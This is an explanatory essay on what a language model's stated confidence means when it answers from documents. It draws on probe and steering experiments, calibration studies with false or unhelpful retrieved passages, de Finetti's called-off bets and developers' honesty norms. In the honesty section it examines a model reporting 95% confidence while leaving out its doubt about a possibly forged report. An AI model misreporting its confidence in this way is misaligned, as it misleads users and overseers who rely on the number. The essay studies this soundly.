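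However, a gap alone proves little. In the earlier example, the model rated five answers 90% and five 60%, and its confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.71. If the model commits to every answer rated 90% and withholds the others, its confidence predicts the decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The gap is then 0.29, even though the model may only have estimated correctness and applied a cut-off.

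Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence could account for. If answers with a token confidence of 70% are typically rated 80%, one that is rated 95% has 15 points left over. If the cut-off explanation is right, these leftovers should be noise that predicts nothing. For the ten-class ratings, they still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64 (range 0.54 to 0.77), but not correctness, with a median of 0.49 (range 0.40 to 0.58). In the reverse analysis, the remainder of token confidence predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63). Stated confidence seems to contain something beyond token confidence that is related to whether the model commits to an answer, but not to whether the answer is correct.

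This analysis uses token confidence to represent the model's evidence about the answer. Kim and Kang's results call for caution here, because the ranking that token confidence produces can depend on the instruction. Reading token confidence from option letters avoids the problem of different wordings, but it doesn't remove the effect of the instruction. In the reasoning models, token confidence was also a poorer measure, and stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare the two.

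The internal evidence depends less on that yardstick. Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4's activations from just after it had answered and before the prompt for the decision. They predicted the decision with an AUROC of up to 0.94 and correctness with about 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the best figures were 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. The model's readiness to commit to an answer therefore seems to form largely after it has produced one.

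Kumaran also tested whether this state affects the decision to abstain. Kumaran subtracted the average activations for answers with low stated confidence from those for answers with high stated confidence, then removed from the resulting direction whatever it shared with the matching direction for token confidence. Pushing Gemma 4's activations along this direction towards low stated confidence made the model abstain more often. Pushing them towards high stated confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model seldom abstained anyway. The direction specific to token confidence also changed how often the model abstained, so stated confidence isn't the only influence. Kumaran didn't run this test on Gemma 3, where the two directions were too similar to separate.

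### A fifth possibility

If Kumaran is right, a stated number may express readiness to stand by the answer, which is neither supposing nor believing and fits none of the four readings set out earlier. The closest attitude that philosophers distinguish is acceptance, as when Zelda collected money for a $50 tip without believing $50 was correct.

Kumaran's questions came without passages, so extending the findings to documents is an inference. A model that has read €412 million in the annual report has found what the user asked for. It may be fully ready to give that answer, and write 95%, without having estimated how likely the figure is to be correct, either in general or supposing the report is accurate. The number would then be high for forged and genuine reports alike. Suppositional confidence would produce the same pattern, so a number that doesn't change with the source's reliability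 is weaker evidence of supposing than it first appears.

But the experiment doesn't rule out belief. A quiz player who misremembers several capitals will announce the answers they feel sure of and keep quiet about the rest. Their confidence will predict which answers they announce much better than which answers are right, because some of their beliefs are false. Kumaran accepts that an estimate of correctness can be inaccurate and still count as confidence. The remaining variation in stated confidence could therefore come from the model's false beliefs about its answers, which guide its decisions as beliefs do.

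### Commitment as a form of belief

One can go further and reply that, for a system known only by its behaviour, believing an answer just means being ready to act on it. Interpretationists hold roughly that a system has beliefs if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) counts behaviour as well explained if the explanation is simpler and makes accurate predictions in a wide range of circumstances. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that every viable theory of this type implies that *language agents*, systems that use a language model to pursue goals, have beliefs. Other theories also require particular structures inside the believer.

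Kumaran's experiment doesn't meet the standard of "a wide range of circumstances" because it involves only one type of decision, whether to show an answer to a user. A belief that revenue was €412 million should also affect bets, loans and tax estimates, while a readiness to give that answer need not.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised two tests of whether a stated probability could be the belief behind a model's decisions. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the patient. The first test requires the decisions to change systematically as the probability rises. The second requires that, among patients with the same stated probability, the decision doesn't help predict who is ill. If a model gives a group of patients 30%, and those it chooses to treat are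 ill more often than the others, it had information that the 30% left out. The models failed the second test, though the strongest failed only slightly. Herrmann and Levinstein object to measuring a model's beliefs with bets because a model can't receive money and may not care about it. The two tests avoid this objection because they don't assume any particular goal.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for a single belief behind many responses. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting social science experiments. For each case, they gave a model 16 different requests, some for a probability and others for a decision given a probability threshold, the penalty for each kind of error, or the odds of a bet. They then used some of the responses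 to estimate one hidden number per case, the model's degree of belief, and used that number to predict the other responses.

For highly capable models, ranking the remaining responses by the hidden number was correct in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons. For the most capable models, predictions stayed accurate on decision types and subject areas the researchers had left out when fitting their method. Weaker models were much less predictable. Stated probabilities were fairly good measures of the hidden number, especially in capable models. Allowing two hidden numbers per case brought no detectable improvement, although a second number might have captured readiness to commit if that were a separate influence on these responses.

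These results count against step 4, but they don't contradict Kumaran's. Smolin and Wilder asked about a patient, a player or an experiment, never about whether the model's earlier answer was right, so the stated numbers couldn't reflect commitment to an earlier answer. A stated number might express a belief when the question is about the world, and a readiness to commit when it is about the model's own answer. This is consistent with Gemma 4's activations, which predicted the decision much better after the answer than before it. Requests for confidence in an answer drawn from a document are usually more like Kumaran's questions.

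### What would decide between them

A credence and a readiness to commit differ most clearly in how they respond to stakes. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses some points and abstaining scores zero. A model should then commit only if its credence is above 0.5 when the penalty is one point, or above 0.9 when the penalty is nine. With a credence of 0.8, it should commit in the first case and abstain in the second, though its credence is the same in both. To test which of the two a stated number reports, researchers could announce the penalty before asking for a confidence figure. Kumaran varied only the prompt that followed the model's rating, so that experiment can't show whether the rating would have changed.

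| What changes | A credence | Readiness to stand by the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer becomes more costly | Stays the same | Falls |
| The model rates the same answer as another person's | Stays the same, unless the person's reliability is evidence | Falls |
| The question comes before the model has answered | Stays the same | Has little to attach to |
| Another decision depends on the same fact | Predicts that decision too | May not predict it |

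Kim and Kang cite earlier work in which a chat model rated its own answer lower when the prompt presented that answer as the user's. This is consistent with the rating expressing a readiness to commit to the answer, although a model might also have learned that users are often wrong.

For a document, researchers would need to combine the stakes test with a decision outside the task. For example, a model might know that an annual report has an 80% chance of being accurate, yet state 95% confidence in its €412 million figure. It then has to decide on a loan that is worth making only if the figure is at least 90% likely to be right. If it approves the loan because it treats the figure as 95% likely, the number is guiding its actions as a belief would, even though the belief is too strong. If it refuses because the accounts may be false, the 95% was not its overall confidence. Raising the penalty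 for a wrong answer would then help to show whether the number was its confidence on the supposition that the report is accurate, which should stay at 95%, or its readiness to give the answer, which should fall.

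## Calibration: what the number is scored against

Researchers can measure a model's calibration whether or not it has beliefs. But they have to decide which answers to count, and when the answers come from documents, that decision can turn a perfect score into a poor one.

### A thousand questions

Take 1,000 questions, each with one passage, in the same proportions as the earlier count of 100 annual reports. The passage is true for 800 questions, and the model gets 760 of them right. The passage is false for the other 200, and the model gets 20 right. It writes a confidence of 0.95 after every answer.

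Over all 1,000 questions, 78% of the answers are right, so the model, which always writes 0.95, is overconfident by 0.17. Over the 800 questions with a true passage, 95% are right, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Counting every answer is appropriate if the 0.95 expresses overall confidence, and counting only the answers from true passages is appropriate if it expresses suppositional confidence. A model that gave the same answers but always wrote 0.78 would be perfectly calibrated over all 1,000 questions and underconfident by 0.17 over the 800.

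| What the model writes | Error over all 1,000 questions | Error over the 800 with a true passage |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.95 | 0.17 too high | None |
| Always 0.78 | None | 0.17 too low |
| 0.95 if the passage is true, 0.10 if it is false | None | None |

The model in the last row can recognise false passages. It reports overall confidence, but on true passages this equals its suppositional confidence because it is certain those passages are true. It is the only one of the three models whose numbers help to find wrong answers. Its AUROC over all 1,000 questions is about 0.90, compared with 0.5 for the other two.

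The other two readings need different tests. If the passage states the model's answer in 950 of the 1,000 cases, 0.95 is perfectly calibrated as a measure of textual support, no matter how many of the passages are false. Testing closed-book confidence requires a separate run without passages, scored on the answers from that run. An answer stated in a fairly reliable passage is right more often than closed-book confidence would suggest.

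The score also depends on the share of passages that the researcher makes false. If half are false, only 52.5% of all answers are right, as with the annual reports. The error over all questions then grows to 0.425 for the model that always writes 0.95, and to 0.255 for the one that always writes 0.78, although 0.78 matched its accuracy on the original mix. The results for true passages don't change. A test with unusually many false passages can therefore make a model look overconfident even if its overall confidence is accurate in ordinary use.

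### Called-off bets

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti found a principled way to score a conditional probability. It starts from an ordinary bet, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes as buying a ticket that pays a fixed stake if a claim is true. De Finetti took a person's degree of belief in the claim to be the price they consider fair for the ticket, divided by the stake.

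A *called-off bet* is cancelled if a stated condition isn't met. *Discovering Early de Finetti's Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* (Baratgin, 2021) traces the idea to a 1928 manuscript. Someone who bets "if I throw a coin, it will show heads" and then doesn't throw the coin can't claim to have won. De Finetti's 1932 lectures use the example of a bet on a football match that the bettors agree to cancel if there is a draw. The earlier ticket on the €412 million figure is a called-off bet because it refunds its price if the annual report is false.

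In a lecture published in 1937, de Finetti derived the ratio formula for conditional probability from such bets. He required that no combination of a person's bets should guarantee a loss. The annual report can illustrate the argument. Suppose a lender is willing to buy or sell two tickets at these prices:

- €0.76 for a ticket that pays €1 if the report is true and the figure is right
- €0.20 for a ticket that pays €1 if the report is false

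Let p be the lender's price for the refundable ticket. One ticket of the first kind and p tickets of the second together pay €1 if the report is true and the figure is right, nothing if the report is true and the figure is wrong, and €p if the report is false. The refundable ticket pays the same in each case, so it should cost the same, and p = 0.76 + 0.20p. This gives p = 0.76 / 0.80 = 0.95, which is P(A | E). If the lender sold the refundable ticket for €0.90, an opponent could buy it, sell the lender the equivalent tickets for €0.76 + €0.18 = €0.94, and gain four cents whatever happened.

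Researchers can score a model's confidence without making it bet. *Proper scoring rules, dominated forecasts, and coherence* explains that de Finetti gave an argument parallel to the betting one, using a quadratic penalty, and showed that it leads to the same standard of coherence. The penalty is the squared difference between the stated number and the outcome (1 or 0). Its average over many answers is the *Brier score*, where lower is better. For a conditional probability, researchers apply the penalty only where the condition holds.

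| What the model writes | Brier score, all 1,000 questions | Brier score, the 800 with a true passage |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.95 | 0.2005 | 0.0475 |
| Always 0.78 | 0.1716 | 0.0764 |

No single number gives the lowest penalty in both columns. A model trained to lower its penalty over all questions will move towards 0.78, and one trained on the called-off version will move towards 0.95.

The called-off version requires two labels for each question, one for whether the answer is right and one for whether the passage is true. The second label must record truth rather than helpfulness, because an accurate report about the wrong company is unhelpful but true, so a bet that depends on its truth still stands. Someone also has to check the passages themselves instead of inferring their truth from whether the answers are right. In the example, that inference would label the passages behind all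 780 right answers true and the rest false. Accuracy on passages labeled true would then be 100%, and 0.95 would look too low by 0.05. For a company's accounts, it may take years to find out whether a passage is true.

### Calibration with retrieved passages

Liu and colleagues measured stated confidence in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each question, a search system supplied three Wikipedia passages. Average ECE over four sets of questions ranged from 0.409 to 0.583, depending on the model and the search method, well above the 0.25 they treat as unsatisfactory.

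Most of this error probably doesn't come from confusing the two readings. Wikipedia is mostly accurate, so few bets conditional on its passages would be called off, and a score for suppositional confidence would count nearly the same answers as a score for overall confidence. A passage that is true but doesn't answer the question gives no reason for high confidence on either reading.

With the plain prompt, every model was better calibrated when given passages. Average ECE ranged from 0.538 to 0.682 without passages and from 0.418 to 0.548 with them. Liu and colleagues suggest that a passage on the right subject may help a model draw on relevant knowledge or identify gaps in it.

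Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, varied how many of the passages were helpful. Their unhelpful passages came from a search and resembled the question without answering it. The next table gives Brier scores for a Llama model on English questions. *Agreement* is the share of 16 sampled answers that match the most common one.

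| Passages in the prompt | Stated confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.445 | 0.127 |
| 10 unhelpful | 0.139 | 0.192 |
| 1 helpful, 9 unhelpful | 0.208 | 0.026 |
| 5 helpful, 5 unhelpful | 0.023 | 0.010 |
| 1 helpful, 19 unhelpful | 0.042 | 0.028 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that calibration gets worse when every passage is unhelpful and becomes very good once one passage helps. The agreement scores fit this, but the stated confidence scores in the table do not. Stated confidence was much better calibrated with ten unhelpful passages than with none. When one passage was helpful, it was better calibrated with 19 unhelpful passages than with nine. Zhou and colleagues also used measures of consistency between answers to find that models are overconfident with only unhelpful passages, and slightly underconfident for most kinds of question once one passage helps.

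These scores also depend on which questions a model chose to answer, because they exclude refusals. Models refused much more often when every passage was unhelpful, even on questions they could answer correctly without a passage. If the refused questions were mostly hard ones, the remaining answers would make the model look better calibrated than it is.

Models often detect when a passage lacks the answer. In *I Don't Know* (2026), a small study with 30 questions, systems built on a GPT model responded "I don't know" in 114 of 120 runs with irrelevant passages, and systems built on a Mistral model did so in all 120. Gaps in a relevant passage were harder to detect. The basic GPT system confidently answered 22 of the 30 questions when given relevant passages and 19 when given incomplete ones. A model can detect a missing answer just by judging whether the passage supports one, but it needs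 other information to detect that a passage is false.

When Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only passages that lacked the answer, its average ECE was 0.258 for passages related to the question and 0.273 for unrelated ones. When they gave it only passages that stated a wrong answer, its average ECE was 0.777, which means it was highly confident in answers that were mostly wrong. The last test has no called-off score, because every passage was false and every bet would be off. An ECE of 0.777 is a serious failure of overall confidence, but it doesn't measure whether the model's suppositional confidence was accurate.

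### When false passages join a true one

In the Llama results at the start, adding two false passages to a true one raised ECE from 0.093 to around 0.5 but left average confidence almost unchanged. The results were similar for a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose ECE rose from 0.108 to between 0.462 and 0.509. Each reading implies a prediction about this change.

| Reading | Effect of adding two passages that give other answers |
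|---|---|
| Overall confidence | Falls, unless the model can tell which passage is right |
| Suppositional, taking every passage as true | Undefined |
| Suppositional, taking only the chosen passage as true | Stays about the same |
| Textual support from the chosen passage | Stays about the same |
| Closed-book confidence | Falls if the model switches to an answer it would otherwise have thought unlikely |

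The steady confidence counts most clearly against the number being overall confidence. The models' accuracy collapsed, so they couldn't tell which passage was right, and a careful reasoner in that position would have become less confident. The steady confidence also counts against closed-book confidence, because many of the new answers came from false passages. The model may instead have taken one passage as true, or judged only whether that passage contained the answer. Kumaran's finding that models readily stand by an answer would also fit.

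But the number could still be overall confidence, badly estimated. A model that trusts its chosen passage completely would write the same numbers as one that only supposes the passage is true, and would get the same ECE. A calibration score can show that a model's confidence leaves out the chance of a false passage, but not why. Telling the two explanations apart requires varying the source's reliability, as in the matched test with the trade newsletter.

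Average confidence rose when Liu and colleagues added to a true passage others that were merely related to the question or irrelevant to it. These additions don't make the answer more likely, whether or not the model is supposing they are true, so some of the overconfidence is an error whatever the number is supposed to mean.

### Token confidence after a false passage

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) looked for the same failure in token probabilities. They took questions that come with a supporting passage and had another model rewrite the passages to contain plausible falsehoods. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times with no passage, with the true passage and with the false one. For the false passages, they analyzed only the questions that a model mostly got right with no passage and mostly got wrong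 with the false one.

Their measure of uncertainty uses *logits*, the raw scores a model gives possible next tokens before converting the scores to probabilities. It adds 1 to each of the top tokens' scores, then divides the number of those tokens by the total, so higher scores mean lower uncertainty. In their example, Qwen2.5-7B names the president of the United States. With no context, the five highest scores add up to 107.15, and the uncertainty is 5 / 112.15, or about 0.045. With the false sentence that "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 election as context, the five highest scores add up to 144.65, and the uncertainty falls to about 0.033. The leading token's probability among those five rises from about 98% to over 99.99%.

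The wider results were similar. Uncertainty stayed low in all three models when they read a passage that contradicted what they knew, although one would expect such a passage to make them less certain. The distribution of uncertainty also narrowed, most of all for Gemma3-12B. Someone who supposed the passage was true would also be nearly certain of the answer it states, so the result fits the suppositional reading better than the overall one.

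It is weak evidence for that reading, though, because copying from the prompt can also raise token confidence. Zhou, Medina and Chawla analysed only the cases in which the model had adopted the false passage's answer, so they left out any question on which doubt led the model to keep its own. Their measure also averages the most certain tokens in each response, which may not be the ones that give the answer. Still, anyone who uses token confidence to catch wrong answers will miss many of those that come from false passages.

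### Falling back on the closed-book answer

Liu and colleagues based their longer prompt on three rules for handling bad passages. One is that the model should ignore irrelevant passages, and another is that it should answer from its own knowledge if no passage helps. The most debatable rule, *Conflict Independence*, is that when passages contradict each other, the model should give roughly the answer and confidence it would have given without any passages.

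The rationale starts from the convention that retrieved text is authoritative. That convention can't hold when passages contradict each other, and the model usually has no reliable way to tell which one is right. If it picks one anyway, it may give a wrong answer with high confidence. Treating the passages as if they were absent avoids this.

Contradictory passages can still be good evidence, and the rule discards it. Suppose a reader starts with a confidence of 0.5 that a company made a profit. Two sources say it did and one says it didn't, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The reader's confidence should rise to 0.8, but the rule returns it to 0.5. The rule also makes it easy for a forger to suppress a true answer, since one forged passage that contradicts several good ones makes the model disregard them all.

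Liu and colleagues accept that a contradictory passage may be right and that a model's own knowledge may be out of date. They defend the rule as a cautious choice that aims at calibration, not at finding the right answer in every conflict. That choice is reasonable for a small model that can't judge sources, or for passages with no information about their source, but much less so for a lender comparing an audited report with an anonymous post.

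Closed-book confidence is also a questionable fallback. Without passages, these models had an average ECE above 0.5, and a model that followed the rule exactly would copy that overconfidence. If the rule improves calibration, it is probably because the model lowers its number when it notices a contradiction. Doing so is closer to reporting overall confidence than to following the rule.

In the example about *The Simpsons*, three passages named different planets, and the untrained Llama chose a wrong one with 80% confidence. After training on the rules, it identified the contradiction, disregarded all three passages and answered "Xenon Prime" with 10% confidence. This is much better calibrated, and the squared penalty falls from 0.64 to 0.01. But one of the three planets was correct, and none of the passages mentions Xenon Prime. Picking one of the three at random, with 33% confidence, would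 have been right a third of the time, but the average penalty would have been about 0.22. A wrong answer with low confidence can therefore score better than a reasonable guess, so calibration scores need to be read alongside accuracy.

The rules also change what the number means from one question to the next, and the output doesn't show when this happens. If two reports contradict each other, the lender receives something like closed-book confidence. If only one report gives a figure, the model answers from it, and the number is conditional on the report being right or reflects only that the report contains the figure.

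### What training on the rules achieved

To train the models, Liu and colleagues had each one answer every training question 16 times. They kept responses that classified the passages correctly and applied the rules. For each question, they chose the response with the lowest squared penalty, which is smaller the closer the stated confidence is to 100% for a right answer or 0% for a wrong one. This left 1,945 examples for each model. The table gives average ECE on their main test, in which some passages were false or unhelpful.

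| Model | Plain prompt | Rules in the prompt | Trained on the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.411 | 0.314 | 0.266 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.366 | 0.323 | 0.264 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407 | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437 | 0.388 | 0.344 |

Average AUROC rose too, from 0.605 to 0.751 for Llama and by smaller amounts for the others. So the trained models' confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which lowering every number by the same amount would not have achieved. ECE improved even more with passages from a real search of Wikipedia, falling from 0.472 to 0.193 for Llama with one search method. On the main test, however, all four models stayed above the 0.25 threshold.

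The reasoning about passages seems to matter. When Liu and colleagues trained models on the same answers and confidence figures without the reasoning, the gains were smaller, and both DeepSeek models became worse calibrated than with the plain prompt. The conflict rule accounts for only part of the improvement. Using the trained model's responses only for questions with two or more passages that suggest an answer gave Llama about half its full gain and Qwen about two-fifths.

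Accuracy rose by one to two percentage points in three models but fell by about five points in Llama, the model with the largest gain in calibration on the main test. One would expect such a drop if a model sometimes sets aside a passage containing the right answer. None of these comparisons tests the conflict rule against a rule that weighs the passages, so they don't show that falling back is the best response to a conflict.

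### Training on passages that are always true

A model can't learn the difference between the two readings from a training set in which every passage is true, because overall and suppositional confidence have the same success rate there. If the 800 true passages were the whole training set, the best constant confidence to report would be 0.95 on either reading. The model would then be overconfident by 0.17 on the full 1,000 questions.

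This training would also discourage justified doubt. Some true passages look unreliable because they are badly written or come from an unknown source. Suppose a model writes 0.60 for these, and 95% of its answers are right, the same share as for the other true passages. Its average penalty is 0.95 × 0.16 + 0.05 × 0.36 = 0.17, compared with 0.0475 if it had written 0.95. Training therefore pushes the model to ignore the warning signs, even though they would have been useful if some of the passages had been false.

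Zhou and colleagues ran a similar experiment, although their passages differed in helpfulness, not truth. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that all came with helpful passages and had the correct answer as the target. They then tested it with ten unhelpful passages for each question.

| Training | Refused | Right answer or appropriate refusal | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 29.0% | 0.325 |
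| Only helpful passages | 0% | 40.0% | 0.204 |
| Only unhelpful passages, with refusal as the target for unknown answers | 42.3% | 62.0% | 0.216 |

The model trained only on helpful passages never refused, even though 60% of its answers were wrong. It had apparently learned that an answer is always available. Its Brier score, which also took refusals into account, nevertheless improved, so a model's calibration score can improve even when it completely loses the ability to say "I don't know". By analogy, a model trained only on true passages might learn that a passage is always right.

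The training set of Liu and colleagues includes false passages, but only alongside a true one. Their other examples combine a true passage with unhelpful ones, or contain only unhelpful ones. So whenever exactly one passage suggests an answer, that passage is true. A model can learn from this that contradiction is a sign of falsehood, which is useful, but it can also learn to fully trust any passage that is the only one to suggest an answer. This is dangerous when the passage is false, as with the lender's forged annual report, which nothing else in the prompt contradicts.

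The rules are unclear about a lone forged passage. Under the formal version, a model should fall back on its own knowledge whenever no passage supports the correct answer, which would include this case. But the model isn't given the correct answer, and under the version in the prompt, it should answer from a lone passage that suggests any answer, right or wrong.

Adding lone false passages to the training set, and scoring every answer, would push the model towards overall confidence. The share of false passages should match what users are likely to encounter, because that share sets the average discount the model learns. The prompts would also need information that helps distinguish good passages from bad ones, such as who published a report and whether anyone audited it. Without that information, the best the model could learn in the 1,000-question example is to write 0.78 every time, and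 the lender would get the same number for a genuine report as for a forged one.

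## Honesty and oversight when the "if" is left out

Suppose the lender asks for last year's revenue and the model answers "€412 million, 95%". The 95% is its suppositional confidence, and its overall confidence is only 78%. If the loan is worth making only when the revenue figure is at least 90% likely to be right, a lender who takes the answer at face value will lend when the model's overall confidence is too low to justify it.

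### Whether the bare number misleads

The argument that this answer misleads the lender has three premises:

- The model offers the 95% as a *sincere assertion*, a statement that a speaker puts forward as true in their own voice.
- The lender takes the 95% as overall confidence.
- The model's overall confidence is lower.

If all three are true, the lender misjudges how confident the model is. The model hasn't strictly said anything false, because 95% is the right figure for P(A | E), but true statements can mislead. For example, someone selling a car can truthfully say that it needed no repairs all year, even if it sat unused in a garage the whole time.

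The exchange looks sincere because the lender asked a direct question and needs the answer for a decision, and nothing marks the reply as fiction or quotation. Philosophers debate whether a language model can assert anything at all, as Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *Assertion and Belief*. That debate affects whether one can call a model dishonest, but the model's numbers can mislead the lender either way, just as an outdated railway timetable can make a traveller miss a train without asserting anything.

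Ordinary English gives some support to the premise that the lender takes the 95% as overall confidence. "There's a 95% chance that revenue was €412 million, but I'm only 78% sure that it was" sounds like a contradiction, but it no longer does if it begins "If the report is accurate". So without the "if", a sentence about the chance of something seems to convey overall confidence. A bare "confidence: 95%" beside an answer is less clear, and some people may read it as a rating of how plainly the report gives the figure.

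To find out how people read the number, researchers could tell survey participants that one report in five is false, show them the exchange, and ask how many of 100 such answers they expect to be right. Replies near 95 would mean that participants took the number as overall confidence. Replies near 78 would mean that they took it as suppositional and allowed for false reports themselves.

An unlabelled overall figure can lead people who make that allowance to an estimate that is too low. If the model's 78% already allows for a false report, a lender who reads it as suppositional will make the allowance twice and arrive at 0.8 × 0.78 + 0.2 × 0.10, or about 64%.

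The remaining premise, that the model's overall confidence is lower, isn't always true. The same 95% could have several explanations.

| What lies behind the 95% | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The model doubts the report but leaves the doubt out | It withholds something the lender needs |
| The model trusts the report completely | It is open about its confidence but too trusting |
| The model is only showing its readiness to stand by the answer | The number doesn't answer the lender's question |

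The lender ends up too confident in every case, but only the model that leaves out its doubt is clearly failing to be honest. Researchers could look for such a doubt by asking the same model, in a separate conversation, how likely the figure is, allowing for errors in the report. A reply near 78% would show that the model could have given a warning, but not that it had made this estimate when it wrote 95%.

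### When the context supplies the "if"

One objection is that listeners often supply the condition themselves. Someone who asks what Buddhism teaches about death, and hears that beings are reborn, doesn't conclude that the speaker believes in rebirth. Likewise, a user who asks about a report they uploaded knows the answer comes from that report.

Such a user may also judge the report better than the model can, and so may prefer the suppositional figure. A user who is 95% sure of the report can combine this with the model's 95%, and 10% if the report is false, to get 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.10, or about 91%. With a bare 78%, the user couldn't tell how much the model had already lowered the figure to allow for a false report.

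The objection is strong for "What revenue does the report give?", because the question mentions the report, just as a question about Buddhist teaching mentions Buddhism. It is weaker for "What was last year's revenue?", which is about the company. It is weaker still when a search system chose the passage, because the user may never have seen the document or may not know that the answer depends on it.

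Context also can't reveal a problem that only the model has detected. The lender may know that the answer comes from the report but not that the report's totals don't add up. And context is easily lost. A colleague who finds "€412 million (95%)" in the lender's memo sees neither the question nor the report.

### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Its honesty norms apply to sincere assertions. They exempt answers within a framework that is clear from context, such as an explanation of what a religious teaching means to its followers. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic uses the term "performative assertions" for statements made as devil's advocate or in character.

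By this standard, the 95% is acceptable if the lender can tell that it assumes the report is accurate. The exemption fits much better when a user asks what the report contains than when they ask about the company and get an answer based on a document they haven't seen.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The October 2025 version counts "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth" as lying by omission (OpenAI, 2025). A drop from 95% to 78% would materially change the lender's understanding, but a model that never considered whether the report was false has not deliberately withheld anything.

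Under the same version, the assistant should be forthright about its confidence and clarify uncertainty whenever needed. Only explicit instructions can override the rule against lying. "Answer using the document below" doesn't explicitly tell the assistant to hide its doubts about the document, so on a natural reading the assistant should still mention them.

OpenAI also allows answers within a framework. In one example, a developer tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the assistant does so when a user asks for its view, even though OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. Users would be in a similar position if a developer told an assistant to treat every company document as true.

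An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranked expressing uncertainty below not lying. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz lists "Express uncertainty" and "State assumptions" as guidelines in that version and "Do not lie" as a user-level rule. Guidelines have the lowest authority in the order given in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. An August 2026 update recorded in the notes clarifies how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises" and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes are relevant to answers based on doubtful documents, because a false report is a false premise.

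### Whether models link assertion to belief

These documents describe how models are meant to behave. Zheng and colleagues tested whether models actually connect asserting something with believing it, with Moore's paradox as the test case. They used sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", which one can suppose but not sensibly assert.

The experiment covered Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open models, each with and without written reasoning. The models were told that someone called Robin sincerely made a Moorean statement, and had to judge whether it made sense. For comparison, other versions of the statement ended with "but that's okay", which is coherent, or "but it isn't", which is a contradiction. Across 200 statements, the models as a whole accepted the coherent version most often, the contradiction least often, and the Moorean version in between. People rank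 the three in the same order. Rewording the Moorean sentence generally didn't make it more acceptable to the models.

Zheng and colleagues then had Robin read the first half of the sentence aloud from a school worksheet and add the second half as a comment. Reading words aloud doesn't commit anyone to believing them, so the sentence should now make sense. The table shows how much this setting changed acceptance on average, in percentage points.

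| What Robin says | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| "The side gate is closed" (from the worksheet), "but I don't believe that" | +53 | +40 |
| A coherent sentence | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" (not from the worksheet) | −4 | +10 |

Most of the models therefore responded to whether Robin was asserting the words or reading them out, not just to the classroom setting. The lender needs a similar distinction, between a model that asserts a revenue figure and one that reads it out of a report.

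Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the models reached these judgements by reasoning about what Robin believes. They described 12 situations and asked each model how likely Robin was to say various sentences in each one. In one situation, the evidence shows that the gate is closed, but Robin believes it is open. Nearly all the models rated Robin as likely to say that the gate isn't closed, so they predicted that people would assert what they believe even against the evidence.

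The researchers also asked the question in reverse, giving each model the Moorean sentence and asking which situations Robin might be in. Many models accepted situations in which, by their own earlier ratings, Robin would never say it. With reasoning switched on, they accepted 27% to 58% of such situations, depending on the model family. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore in their written reasoning more than 89% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and were applying a remembered rule, but caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

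All of these questions are about Robin, so the study doesn't show that a model's own "95%" expresses what it believes. A model can know that people normally believe what they assert without following that norm in its own answers. The reverse test also suggests that when one model reads another's output, it may misjudge what the other model believed.

### How the condition drops out of a chain

Companies increasingly connect models so that one model's output becomes another's input. Suppose one model reads the revenue figure from a company's annual report, a second uses it to calculate the profit margin, and a third uses the margin to estimate how much the company can afford to borrow. Each model is 95% likely to be right if its input is right, and the report is 80% likely to be accurate. Suppose also that a wrong input never leads to a right output.

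| Stage | Confidence the model reports | Chance that the result is right |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report | – | 0.80 |
| Revenue figure | 0.95 | 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 |
| Profit margin | 0.95 | 0.76 × 0.95 = 0.72 |
| Borrowing limit | 0.95 | 0.72 × 0.95 = 0.69 |

The supervisor sees a borrowing limit reported with 95% confidence, although it has only a 69% chance of being right. This can happen without a reporting mistake anywhere in the chain. Each 95% is correct if the input is right, but the next model receives the number without that condition. The condition is easily lost when systems exchange data in fixed fields, such as one for the answer and one for the confidence.

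The 0.69 assumes that any error makes the final answer wrong. If the last model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company can afford the loan, a wrong margin might still lead to the right answer half the time. The chance of a right answer would then be 0.72 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.5, or about 0.82, which is still well below 0.95. Longer chains are less reliable, and with ten steps the chance falls to 0.48 if any error makes the final answer wrong.

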